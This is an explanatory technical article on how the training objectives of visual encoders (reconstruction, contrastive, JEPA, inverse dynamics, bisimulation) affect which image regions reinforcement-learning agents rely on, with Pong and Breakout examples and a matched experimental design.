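# How the training objective of a visual representation changes which image regions an agent's policy relies on

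## What is being compared

A visual agent is a program that chooses actions from images, such as one that plays a video game from the screen or steers a robot arm from a camera. Most visual agents have two parts, both usually neural networks. The encoder turns the image into a representation, a vector or grid of numbers that is usually much smaller than the image. The policy turns the representation into an action, or into a probability for each action. The encoder's training objective is the loss it learns to minimise. Of the many objectives available, one trains the encoder to keep enough detail to redraw the image, and another trains it to keep whatever reveals which action the agent took between two frames. The first penalises an encoder for losing the pattern on the wall behind a robot, but the second may not, so agents built on the two encoders could well rely on different parts of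 the same image.

The usual evidence for such a difference is a saliency map, which scores each part of the image by its influence on the agent's output. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) has a typical example, in which a simulated arm must reach a target. In the first frame of each episode, the saliency map of an agent trained with the paper's redundancy-reducing objective concentrated on the target, while the maps of the rival agents spread more widely. *R2-Dreamer* takes this as strong qualitative evidence that the objective favours compact and relevant representations. Whether the maps support that conclusion depends on what it means for an agent to rely on part of an image, and on how much the encoder's objective determines that reliance.

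### One frame of Pong

The Atari game Pong is simple enough to follow from pixels to action. The agent moves the right paddle up and down, a built-in opponent moves the left one, and each side tries to get the ball past the other. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) trained a small network on this game. Preprocessing removes each frame's colour, shrinks it by half and crops it to 80 by 80 pixels, leaving 6,400 brightness values between 0 and 1. Four convolutional layers then each slide 32 small filters across their input in steps of two pixels, halving its height and width. The fourth layer outputs a grid of 5 by 5 positions with 32 numbers at each, or 800 numbers in all.

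If we draw the line there, those 800 numbers are the representation, and everything after them is the policy. The policy then begins with a recurrent layer of 256 units, which carries over information from earlier frames. A final layer produces one number, a logit, for each available action, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the ball is coming in high, "up" might get a probability of 0.8, with the other actions sharing the rest. The final layer also outputs an estimate of future reward.

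The boundary between encoder and policy could go elsewhere. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes encoders that pass the convolutional grids through fully connected layers to produce the representation. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022) define the encoder as the part of the network that computes the representation, which in their main experiments is every layer but the last. The choice is harmless as long as the boundary is in the same place for every agent in a comparison. If one agent's policy is a single layer and another's is a deep network, the agents differ in more than their training objective.

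### How the two parts get their weights

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays, collects reward, and adjusts its weights to collect more. Two families of algorithm recur in the comparisons. Value-based methods such as DQN learn to predict the future reward of each action, then pick the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the action probabilities directly.

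Behaviour cloning needs no reward. Someone records an expert's play as pairs of an image $x$ and the action $a$ that the expert took, and training makes the expert's actions as probable as possible under the policy. The loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)}\left[\log \pi(a \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent gives to action $a$ on seeing image $x$, and the average runs over the recorded pairs.

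Either loss can train the encoder along with the policy, since the error passes back through the whole network. Alternatively, the encoder can have its own objective, and Chen and colleagues tried both common ways of doing this. In pre-training, the encoder learns from its own objective before the policy is trained. In joint training, the encoder's objective is an auxiliary loss that the network minimises at the same time as the policy's loss.

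After pre-training, the experimenter can either fine-tune the encoder, adjusting its weights while the policy learns, or freeze it, holding its weights fixed. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, which was reasonable because their goal was better imitation. But fine-tuning makes it harder to tell what the pre-training objective did to the representation, because by the end of training the policy's loss has shaped it too.

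### Reliance, and three cases for any region

A policy relies on a region of the image if changing what the region shows changes the policy's output. The definition refers to an intervention because ordinary play may not reveal which region a policy relies on. In Pong, for example, the built-in opponent follows the ball, so an agent that steers by the opponent's paddle would look much the same as one that steers by the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against this kind of opponent may use its paddle as an extra clue to where the ball is.

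Delfosse and colleagues settled the question by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The ball and the rules didn't change, so any drop in score had to come from a change in the agent's outputs. Agents that had mastered the ordinary game dropped to the level of random play. A second test keeps both paddles visible, but after the opponent returns the ball, it stays still until the agent hits the ball back. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that on this "lazy enemy" version, DQN fell from 19 points to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6.

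Whether a policy relies on an image region depends on how the region is changed. *JAXtari* (2026), a version of the Atari games built for easy modification, can shift the opponent sideways in Pong, randomise its movement or turn the player's paddle red, and a policy may react to one of these changes but not another. The network of Greydanus and colleagues receives two colours of equal brightness as the same number, so swapping one for the other cannot affect its output. Because even a shift in a probability from 0.80 to 0.79 is a change in the output, a sensible comparison sets a threshold and averages over many frames.

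With the network cut into encoder and policy, any region (for a given change to it) falls under one of three cases:

- Missing: the change leaves the representation as it was. No policy that sees only the representation can react.
- Ignored: the representation changes, but the policy's output does not.
- Used: the representation changes, and the output changes with it.

All three occur in the agents that Delfosse and colleagues built to be readable. These agents replace the learned representation with an explicit list of objects, their positions and the distances between them, and their policy is a decision tree that a person can follow. On Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, even though the ball's position was in the list. The researchers then deleted the opponent from the list and trained again. The new agent could play both the ordinary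 game and a version with an invisible opponent. In an ordinary visual agent, the training objective, rather than a person, determines what information is removed, and there is no list of objects to check.

An encoder can discard an image region without losing the information the policy needs from it, if another region carries the same information. For example, an agent could still play Pong well if its encoder dropped the ball's pixels entirely, because the position of the opponent's paddle indicates the ball's height to within a small error. A high score therefore does not prove that the encoder kept the object we would expect the agent to need.

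### What the objective limits and what it leaves open

The same point has a compact form in calculus. Write $x$ for the image, $z$ for the representation and $y$ for one output of the policy, say the logit for "up". The image affects the output only by way of the representation, so the chain rule gives, for pixel $i$,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

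In each term, the first factor is how much the policy's output changes when component $k$ of the encoder's representation changes, and the second is how much that component changes when the pixel changes. The objective used to train a frozen encoder determines the second factor but does not directly affect the first.

Suppose, for example, that an encoder outputs two components, $z_1$, which responds to the ball, and $z_2$, which responds to the opponent's paddle. Neither responds to the score display at the top of the screen. Policies A and B use this same frozen encoder and compute the logit as a weighted sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

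| Region | Encoder's gradients $(z_1, z_2)$ | Policy A, weights (0, 1.5) | Policy B, weights (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (0.9, 0) | 0 | 1.35 |
| Opponent's paddle | (0, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Score display | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The objective limits the policy in that no choice of policy weights can make it respond to the score display. But A and B rely on different objects even though they share an encoder, and therefore an objective. Whether training produces A or B depends on the reward or the demonstrations, on the learning algorithm, and partly on luck.

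A region can get a zero in a saliency map either because the policy ignores it or because the encoder didn't keep it. In the table, policy A has a zero for the ball for the first reason and a zero for the score display for the second. Only examining the representation can distinguish the two cases. A map of the encoder alone shows what the representation keeps, but not what the policy uses. Chen and colleagues made such maps for a contrastively trained encoder (one that learns to tell images apart), which responded mainly to the foreground in one task and to the background in another.

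Gradients describe very small changes, so a gradient of zero at one image does not rule out a response to a large change. Contributions can also cancel. If a pixel raises $z_1$ and $z_2$ equally and the policy takes their difference, the sum is zero even though the policy uses both. The limit itself does not depend on gradients, because the policy must produce the same output for two images with the same representation, but it holds only if the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning can restore content that pre-training dropped, and with an auxiliary loss, the policy's own loss changes the encoder from the start. In those set-ups, the objective influences what the policy can use but no longer strictly limits it. Recurrent policies add a further complication, because they may respond to the ball as it appeared a few frames ago.

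### What a saliency map adds

Saliency maps are meant to estimate reliance without a new experiment for every object. Most attribution methods, which compute the scores in these maps, use either gradients or perturbations. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, which is the left-hand side of the equation above. Perturbation methods alter the image patch by patch and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, blur a small area so that the position of an object in it, such as the ball, becomes uncertain. Attention maps differ from both kinds of saliency map because they show the weights that a transformer (a common type of network) gives to patches of the image. Those weights are an intermediate step in the computation and need not equal the patches' influence on the action.

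Saliency maps can reveal differences between agents that are not visible in their play. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents saw random values in the same place. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference. When 31 students judged which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, 48% picked the one with the hints after seeing plain video, and 26% did so after seeing the maps.

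In Pong, the maps that Delfosse and colleagues computed for their DQN and PPO agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, but similar agents collapsed when the opponent vanished. The maps were not exactly wrong, since they included the opponent's paddle, but a highlighted ball did not mean that the agent could play from the ball. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that saliency summaries cannot by themselves establish that a policy uses a feature, and they pair theirs with tests of behaviour.

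### Equal scores, different failures

One of those tests shows that agents with similar scores can rely on different parts of the image, and that this can affect how they perform when the image changes. Beylier and colleagues trained agents with four learning algorithms on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents trained with A2C, PPO and QR-DQN all ended near 400 points, but about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks in the QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% in the other two. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of them.

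Which agent is more fragile can also depend on the visual change. In the maze game Amidar, Blüml and colleagues measured scores of 867 for DQN and 666 for a variant called i-DQN, with overlapping confidence intervals. Making the player look like a paint roller cut DQN's score to 71 and left i-DQN's at 529. Turning the enemies into pigs left DQN's score at 480 and cut i-DQN's to 70. Testing only one of these changes would have made one agent seem robust in general when it was not.

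These agents differ in their learning algorithm rather than in a separate objective for the encoder, so they demonstrate the problem but reveal little about its cause. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) comes closer to identifying the cause. The researchers trained DQN and PPO on the same maze, with the same images and the same network up to its output layers, until both solved it. DQN's representation was similar for positions that play equivalent roles in the maze's symmetric layout, while PPO's was similar for positions that call for the same action. Because the two algorithms also gather their training data differently, the researchers added a third, which learns values as DQN does but gathers data as PPO does. Its representation resembled DQN's. This is good evidence that the objective shapes what a representation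 treats as similar, but it does not show which regions of the image each policy relies on.

Before computing any maps, the experimenter predicts from each objective which regions the encoder should keep, and fixes masks that mark the task-relevant ones (the pixels of objects that bear on which action is best). The experimenter then trains agents that differ in the objective and as little as possible in anything else, maps the regions each agent appears to rely on, using the same images for every agent, and scores the maps against the masks to measure how focused they are. To test the maps, the experimenter changes both the relevant objects and the distractors, which are visible things with no bearing on the best action, and checks whether outputs and scores change as the maps imply. Finally, the experimenter decides how much of a difference came from the objective and how much from the policy,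 the task or the random seed.

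## Predicting from the objective what the encoder will keep

We can predict what an encoder will keep by estimating how much its loss would rise if the representation left a given object out. The encoder should keep an object if leaving it out would raise the loss a lot. It may also keep objects that have no effect on the loss, because few objectives penalise an encoder for keeping too much.

An invented game shows how the answers differ. Each frame has 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. A white ball covers 4 pixels (2 by 2), and a white paddle, 2 pixels wide and 8 tall, slides up and down one edge. A background texture covers another 5,000 pixels, each varying independently with a variance of 0.01. Everything else is black. The agent has to meet the ball with the paddle, so the texture is a distractor. The texture is new in every frame in the "flickering" version of the game,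 and changes only between episodes in the "still" version.

### Redrawing the image

A reconstruction objective adds a decoder $d$, which tries to redraw the image $x$ from the representation $z$. The loss is the squared error summed over pixels:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - d(z)\rVert^2.$$

A decoder that knows nothing about a pixel does best by outputting the pixel's average, so its expected error is the pixel's variance. Leaving out the texture therefore adds 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 to the total error, while leaving out the ball adds about 4 and leaving out the paddle adds at most 16. This is the usual argument that reconstruction favours large backgrounds over small objects. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) calls the result "object-vanishing".

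These totals can mislead because a small representation can store only a few numbers, so it matters how much each one reduces the reconstruction error. If the texture pixels vary independently, storing one of them reduces the error by only 0.01, while storing the ball's two coordinates reduces it by 4. An encoder that can compute those coordinates should therefore keep the ball and drop the texture. A linear encoder cannot compute them from pixels, and the best single number it can devote to the ball reduces the error by about 0.002, so it should favour even independent texture pixels over the ball. If the texture is instead a single pattern that brightens and dims as a whole, one number removes its entire error of 50, and either encoder should keep the texture first. With reconstruction, the main concern is therefore backgrounds that a few numbers can describe, such as changes in lighting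 or scrolling scenery.

What the encoder keeps also depends on which image the decoder has to draw. Chen and colleagues describe a variant in which the decoder draws a later frame. Storing a flickering texture is then no longer useful, because no representation of the present frame can help the decoder draw it, though storing a still texture is as useful as before.

Masked autoencoding hides a random set $M$ of image patches, usually most of them, and the encoder sees only the visible ones, $x_{\text{vis}}$. The loss is the error on the hidden patches:

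$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i \in M}\lVert x_i - d(f(x_{\text{vis}}))_i\rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the encoder. Visible content lowers this loss only if it helps to predict hidden content. Independent texture pixels never do, but a pattern that brightens as a whole does, since one visible patch gives the brightness of the rest. The ball fares poorly. With patches of 12 by 12 pixels, it lies wholly inside one patch in about six frames out of seven. If that patch is hidden, nothing visible shows where the ball is. If it is visible, the loss does not cover it, and the ball is useful only as a sign that no hidden patch contains one. Masked autoencoding thus gives the encoder little reason to store the ball's exact position, although transformer encoders usually keep a separate vector for every patch and may retain it anyway.

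### Telling images apart

Contrastive objectives have no decoder. The encoder receives $K$ pairs of related images and must make the two members of each pair more similar to each other than to the other images in the batch. The usual loss is InfoNCE:

$$L_{\text{NCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp s(z_i, z_i')}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp s(z_i, z_j')}\right],$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the representations of a pair, $s$ measures their similarity, and the mismatched images in the sum are the negatives. In one common form, the pair consists of two augmented views of the same frame, which are copies altered by random cropping, recolouring and the like. In another, it consists of two successive frames.

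An encoder that cannot match the pairs at all has a loss of $\log K$, which is 9 bits for a batch of 512. A texture that identifies every frame supplies all 9 bits. The ball could nearly do the same, since it has 6,889 possible positions, or almost 13 bits. The paddle has only 77 positions, or about 6 bits. Encoding the ball would therefore reduce the loss nearly as much as encoding the texture. But once the encoder has learned one of them well enough to match the pairs, hardly any gradient remains for learning the other, and 5,000 pixels of texture are probably easier to learn than 4 pixels of ball.

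With two views of one frame, the choice of augmentation can reverse this prediction, because only content that survives the augmentation helps to match the views. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe augmentation in contrastive losses as a way to add prior knowledge about what the task is invariant to. If we pasted a different texture into each view of our game, the texture would no longer match and the encoder should drop it. But the prior knowledge can be wrong. For example, random erasing, which Ma and colleagues list among the standard augmentations, would sometimes delete the whole ball from one view, making the ball a less reliable cue for matching.

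If the positive pair is two successive frames and the negatives come from other episodes, the still texture is the easiest cue for identifying the pair. It is identical in both frames and different in the negatives, while the ball has moved.

### Predicting the next representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. In the form that recurs in work on agents, a predictor $g$ takes the current representation and the action:

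$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z).$$

The second term, the regulariser $R$, prevents collapse, in which the encoder reaches zero loss by giving every image the same representation. VICReg, a popular version, requires each component of the representation to vary across the batch and to be uncorrelated with the others. Other versions use InfoNCE or stop gradients from flowing through the target.

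Keeping a flickering texture raises this loss because its next values are unpredictable, while keeping a still texture lowers it. Sobal and colleagues showed that an encoder can reach zero loss by copying the background and ignoring everything else. In our game, such an encoder would output a few hundred texture pixels, scaled up tenfold so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and nothing about the ball or the paddle. The predictor would repeat its input, so the prediction error would be zero. The scaling would satisfy the variance requirement, and the pixels would satisfy the covariance requirement because they are independent.

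When the predictor just repeats its input, the prediction term becomes the squared change in the representation from one step to the next. This is the loss of Slow Feature Analysis, an older method that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes with the same requirements of fixed variance and no correlation. This equivalence is the basis for the claim that joint-embedding prediction favours slow features, meaning whatever changes least over time.

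Sobal and colleagues tested the claim on a million 17-frame videos, each 28 by 28 pixels, of a dot moving on a noisy background. After training each model, they froze it and fitted a linear probe, a single layer trained to predict the dot's position from the representation. When the noise changed in every frame, the probe could recover the position under all the objectives they tried. When the noise stayed fixed within a video, the probe failed on the two JEPA versions but worked on the reconstruction model with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. The probe worked well in every condition on the model trained with inverse dynamics, which predicts the action between two frames.

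A second dataset had three dots, each on its own colour channel. The recorded actions moved one dot, unrecorded random actions moved another, and the third stayed still for the whole video. The probe's errors, in units of the image's width, were as follows.

| Objective | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
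| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

Inverse dynamics kept only the dot that the actions moved, and the JEPA versions did well only on the dot that did not move. However, these probes read the predictor's output as it rolls forward through the video, so an error may come from either the predictor or the encoder. InfoNCE's 0.193 on the controlled dot is close to the 0.180 that a fully supervised network scored on the random dot, whose path was unpredictable. InfoNCE's encoder may well have recorded where both moving dots started, while its predictor failed to apply the actions.

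In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced the failure on the moving dot and on video of a real pendulum, and traced it to the choice of negatives. Both of their models drew negatives from other videos, which could be told apart perfectly by their fixed backgrounds alone. When they instead drew negatives from other moments of the same video, the background was identical in every comparison and could not lower the loss. The probe's error dropped to about that of a supervised network. This fix worked least well when the noise took about as long to change as the video lasted, and it requires each video to cover a good range of positions. A comparison of agents therefore has to record where the negatives came from, because knowing that an objective is contrastive is not enough to predict whether the encoder will keep the background.

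Slowness turns out to be an incomplete account in another way. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that JEPA selects whole sets of features. Under a limit on capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps the set $S$ that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$, and the mutual information $I$ measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A traffic light that changes at random is impossible to predict, but its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. An encoder that keeps the cyclist may therefore keep the light as well. In simple image sequences built for the purpose, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to decode as it grew more useful for predicting others. Strengthening the links within one set of features could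 also push out a competing set that had not itself changed.

Under the set account, the prediction for our game depends on who was playing when the data were recorded. The encoder has a reason to keep the ball's position if the player followed the ball, because it then helps to predict where the paddle goes next, but not if the paddle moved at random. Even with a player who followed the ball, the encoder may drop fast objects. Levy and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Karmann and others in which a JEPA model of Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. They explain that the score is almost certain to stay the same over one time step, whereas the ball can add much more uncertainty. Changing the time step can therefore change what the encoder keeps.

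*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026) varies the time step within a single model by stacking encoders, each predicting twice as far ahead as the one below. One of its environments contains a controlled agent and a distractor that moves smoothly but occasionally teleports. Probes could recover the agent's position at all four levels, but the distractor's position became harder to recover at higher levels, where a teleport is more likely to occur within the predicted interval. This selection depended on a difference in speed, and the higher levels discarded little in datasets where the fastest component of the scene changed less than twice as quickly as the slowest.

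### Recovering the action

An inverse-dynamics objective trains a small network $h$ to name the action taken between two frames:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log h(a_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1})\right].$$

In our game, the encoder needs little besides the paddle to minimize this loss. If the paddle has moved up, the action was "up". Neither version of the texture helps predict the action, which is why the objective is attractive, but in most frames the ball does not help either. The ball is useful only in a few cases, such as when the paddle is pressed against the end of its track and the action has no visible effect. If the recorded player followed the ball, the ball's position then suggests which way the player was pushing.

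An encoder that drops the ball makes the game unplayable, however well its policy trains. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call a representation sufficient if, whenever two states share the same representation, every action has the same best achievable future reward in both. An objective is sufficient if every representation that maximises it is. They examined three:

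- Forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$, measures how well the current representation and the action predict the next representation.
- State-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, measures how much a later representation reveals about the action.

Only forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. The researchers used small counterexamples to show that state-only information and inverse information are not. The counterexample for state-only information has four states, two of which lead to the same next states under random play but need different actions to reach the reward. A representation can merge those two states without lowering the objective, but the best policy using it gets half the possible return. A similar counterexample works against inverse information, even with an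 added term for predicting the current reward. Our game illustrates why that term doesn't help. The reward is zero while the ball is in flight, wherever the ball is, so predicting the reward doesn't require the ball's position.

To test whether the theory applied to images, Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random moves in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit, froze them, and trained policies on top. The inverse encoder failed to capture the position of the fruit, which the agent cannot control, and its policies learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In a variant where the paddle has a gripper that must be open, the state-only encoder's output predicted whether the gripper was open no better than chance. A single action fully determines the gripper's state, so without the action, its current state does not help predict its next one. The forward-information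 encoder worked well in both games. The results held when ten coloured circles appeared at random behind the game, and in the original game when the circles bounced around the screen.

The theorem by Rakelly and colleagues assumes an encoder that reaches the true maximum of forward information and therefore keeps everything predictable. This assumption explains the apparent conflict with the moving-dot experiments, where an encoder trained with an action-conditioned contrastive loss (a way of maximising forward information) lost the dot that the actions moved. In practice, the InfoNCE estimate of information cannot exceed $\log K$, and a still background can supply all of that. Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that an encoder with limited capacity might use it on a complex moving background. A sufficient representation also need not give a focused saliency map, because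 an encoder that keeps everything predictable keeps the predictable distractors too.

Multi-step inverse models address part of the ball problem. They predict the action $a_t$ from $z_t$ and a representation several steps later, $z_{t+k}$, so they favour things that the agent affects only after a delay. Once the paddle has hit the ball, the ball's path depends partly on how the paddle moved, so storing the ball helps predict the action. Storing a moving background still doesn't help, because no action ever influences it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) has the same goal. It extends a single-step inverse model through time with a recursive measure of similarity, so that the encoder retains what the agent can control in the long run. But neither method gives the encoder a reason to keep an object that the agent can never influence, such as the falling fruit,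 because each episode ends when the fruit lands.

Training with actions also has a theoretical advantage over training on video alone. Gulati and Nemenman cite analyses by Misra and others (2024) and Efroni and others (2022) in which learning a representation from video alone can be exponentially hard if the irrelevant noise is correlated over time. A practical compromise is to keep the inverse loss and add a second loss that requires information about the ball. In *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained one encoder on both an inverse-dynamics loss and a value-prediction loss. They report near-expert imitation in most of their environments, even though the learner's images contained visual disturbances that the expert's did not.

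### Copying actions and predicting rewards

Behaviour cloning requires much less information than a contrastive objective. With three possible actions (up, down and stay), the expert's choice carries at most 1.6 bits per frame, compared with the 9 bits of the contrastive batch. If the expert just follows the ball, the encoder only has to keep whether the ball is above, below or level with the paddle. It can discard the ball's horizontal position along with the texture.

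That prediction assumes plenty of demonstrations. With only a few hundred frames, the texture identifies each frame, so the network could learn the expert's actions by memorising textures. Any feature that happens to accompany the expert's choices predicts those choices as well as the ball does, as the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues did.

Reward prediction trains the representation to give the immediate reward, and value prediction trains it to give the discounted sum of future rewards. One common form of the value loss is

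$$L_{\text{val}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r_t + \gamma\, V(z_{t+1}) - Q(z_t, a_t)\big)^2\right],$$

where $Q$ predicts the future reward of an action, $V$ predicts the future reward from the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose that returning the ball earns one point. Immediate reward depends on the ball only at the moment of contact. Value carries that dependence back in time: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a return 50 steps away is already worth 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The texture predicts neither quantity, so both losses allow the encoder to drop it.

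As the agent improves, a value loss can also do less to make the encoder represent the ball. If the policy returns every ball, the expected reward hardly depends on the ball's height. The value of each action still depends on it, because the agent would miss if it moved the wrong way. An encoder trained to predict $Q$ for every action should therefore be more likely to keep information about the ball than one trained to predict only the state's value.

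### Bisimulation

Most of the objectives so far permit the encoder to drop a distractor without penalising it for keeping one. Bisimulation adds the penalty. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward for every action and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use a graded version, in which the distance between two states is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between their next-state distributions:

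$$d(s_i, s_j) = |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W\big(P_i, P_j; d\big).$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution over the states that may follow $s_i$ under the current policy. The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the least average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The encoder learns to make distances between representations match distances between states, with the loss

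$$L_{\text{bis}} = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W\big(\hat P_i, \hat P_j\big)\Big)^2,$$

in which $\hat P_i$ and $\hat P_j$ come from a learned model that predicts the next representation.

If two frames of our game differ only in texture, their current and future rewards are the same, so the distance between them is zero and any difference between their representations raises the loss. If two frames both show the ball ten steps away, but the policy will return it in one and miss it in the other, the rewards differ by one point ten steps later. The distance is then about 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90, so the encoder has to represent the two frames differently.

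Zhang and colleagues tested their method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), on simulated robots against plain, moving-circle and natural-video backgrounds. An agent that learns by reconstruction generally did best on plain backgrounds. DBC's performance stayed steady as the backgrounds became more complex, while the reconstruction and contrastive agents did worse. Agents trained with moving-circle backgrounds could also handle natural video they had never seen. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent trained on reward alone, but the driving results come from three random seeds.

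A policy could reach such scores by ignoring a background that its encoder had kept. A two-dimensional plot of the representations is better evidence about the encoder. In that plot, frames with similar robot poses lay close together even when their backgrounds were very different. An encoder trained by reconstruction did not group frames this way.

The method's theoretical guarantee is weak at realistic settings. If an encoder merges states that lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, the error in the optimal value is at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, where $c$ is the weight on the next-state term in a rescaled version of the distance. With $\gamma = c = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound does not exclude any possible error.

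A trained encoder can also keep information that an ideal bisimulation would discard. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) reports an experiment in a two-dimensional maze whose observations included five extra dimensions of random noise. Encoders trained with the loss of Zhang and colleagues retained noise that was correlated over time. The paper attributes this to the learned model of the next representation. DBC trains its encoder partly to make that model accurate, so, like JEPA, it also tends, to a degree, to keep whatever is predictable. In our game, this tendency would favour the still texture.

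Bisimulation's reliance on reward can limit transfer to new tasks. An encoder trained on a walking task also worked for standing and running, but Zhang and colleagues expect that it would ignore objects a later task might require the robot to pick up. Defining the distance by the current policy causes another problem. If the policy returns both a high ball and a low ball after the same number of steps, the two frames have a distance of zero even though they call for opposite actions. In DBC, the value loss also trains the encoder and can keep such frames apart, but this means that the bisimulation objective alone doesn't determine what the encoder keeps.

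### Where the predictions fail

These predictions fail most often because the encoder has enough capacity to keep information its objective doesn't require. Even random weights preserve a good deal of information. In the three-dot experiment, an untrained network located the controlled dot better than guessing did. Reconstruction may have kept the dot in bright noise partly because its representation had 512 numbers for an image of only 784 pixels. To prevent the inverse encoder from simply retaining the whole image, Rakelly and colleagues penalized the information in its representation as strongly as they could without making the action predictions worse. Their encoder's loss of the fruit therefore shows what inverse dynamics allows an encoder to discard, but an encoder trained without the penalty might keep the fruit.

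Augmentation can matter more than the objective. Chen and colleagues found that adding a representation objective improved on plain behaviour cloning on average, but that well-tuned augmentation of the cloning images gave the same benefit without one. Augmentations also tend to be used with particular objectives. In their experiments, the two contrastive methods used them during representation learning, while the reconstruction and inverse-dynamics methods did not. If the contrastive agent in such a comparison responds less to the background, the cause may be random recolouring rather than the objective.

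Fine-tuning makes these predictions less reliable, but not useless. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned agents on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs. Agents whose pre-training involved reconstructing the current frame had a final score of 458, and those that reconstructed the next frame scored 482, compared with 669 after inverse dynamics and 687 after contrastive learning between augmented views. The pre-training objective evidently still mattered, though we cannot tell from the scores which image regions were responsible. In our game, behaviour cloning puts strong pressure on the encoder to restore a ball it had lost, but much less pressure to remove a texture it had kept, because the policy can reach the same loss by giving the texture no weight.

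## Training agents that differ only in the objective

Testing such predictions requires agents that differ in the objective and in nothing else that could change which regions they rely on. Published methods rarely differ only in the objective. A contrastive method usually has its own augmentations, a reconstruction method has a decoder and perhaps a larger representation, and each has a learning rate tuned for it. If agents trained with two such methods have different saliency maps, the objective is only one of several possible causes.

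### The matched design

To compare reconstruction, contrastive learning between two views, and inverse dynamics on the ball-and-paddle game, we record one set of games, including the actions, and train every encoder on it. If the agents learned from their own play instead, an objective that sped up learning would also change which frames its encoder was trained on. The control agents should use the same recording. In one of their three benchmark suites, Chen, Toyer and colleagues gave the encoders extra recordings of random play that the plain behaviour-cloning agents were not given. This was realistic, since random play is easy to record, but any difference from plain cloning on those tasks could come from the extra images.

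The encoders need the same layers and representation size. Each objective also needs its own parts, such as a decoder for reconstruction. These parts take the representation as input, so we can discard them after pre-training, and every policy then starts from the same kind of input.

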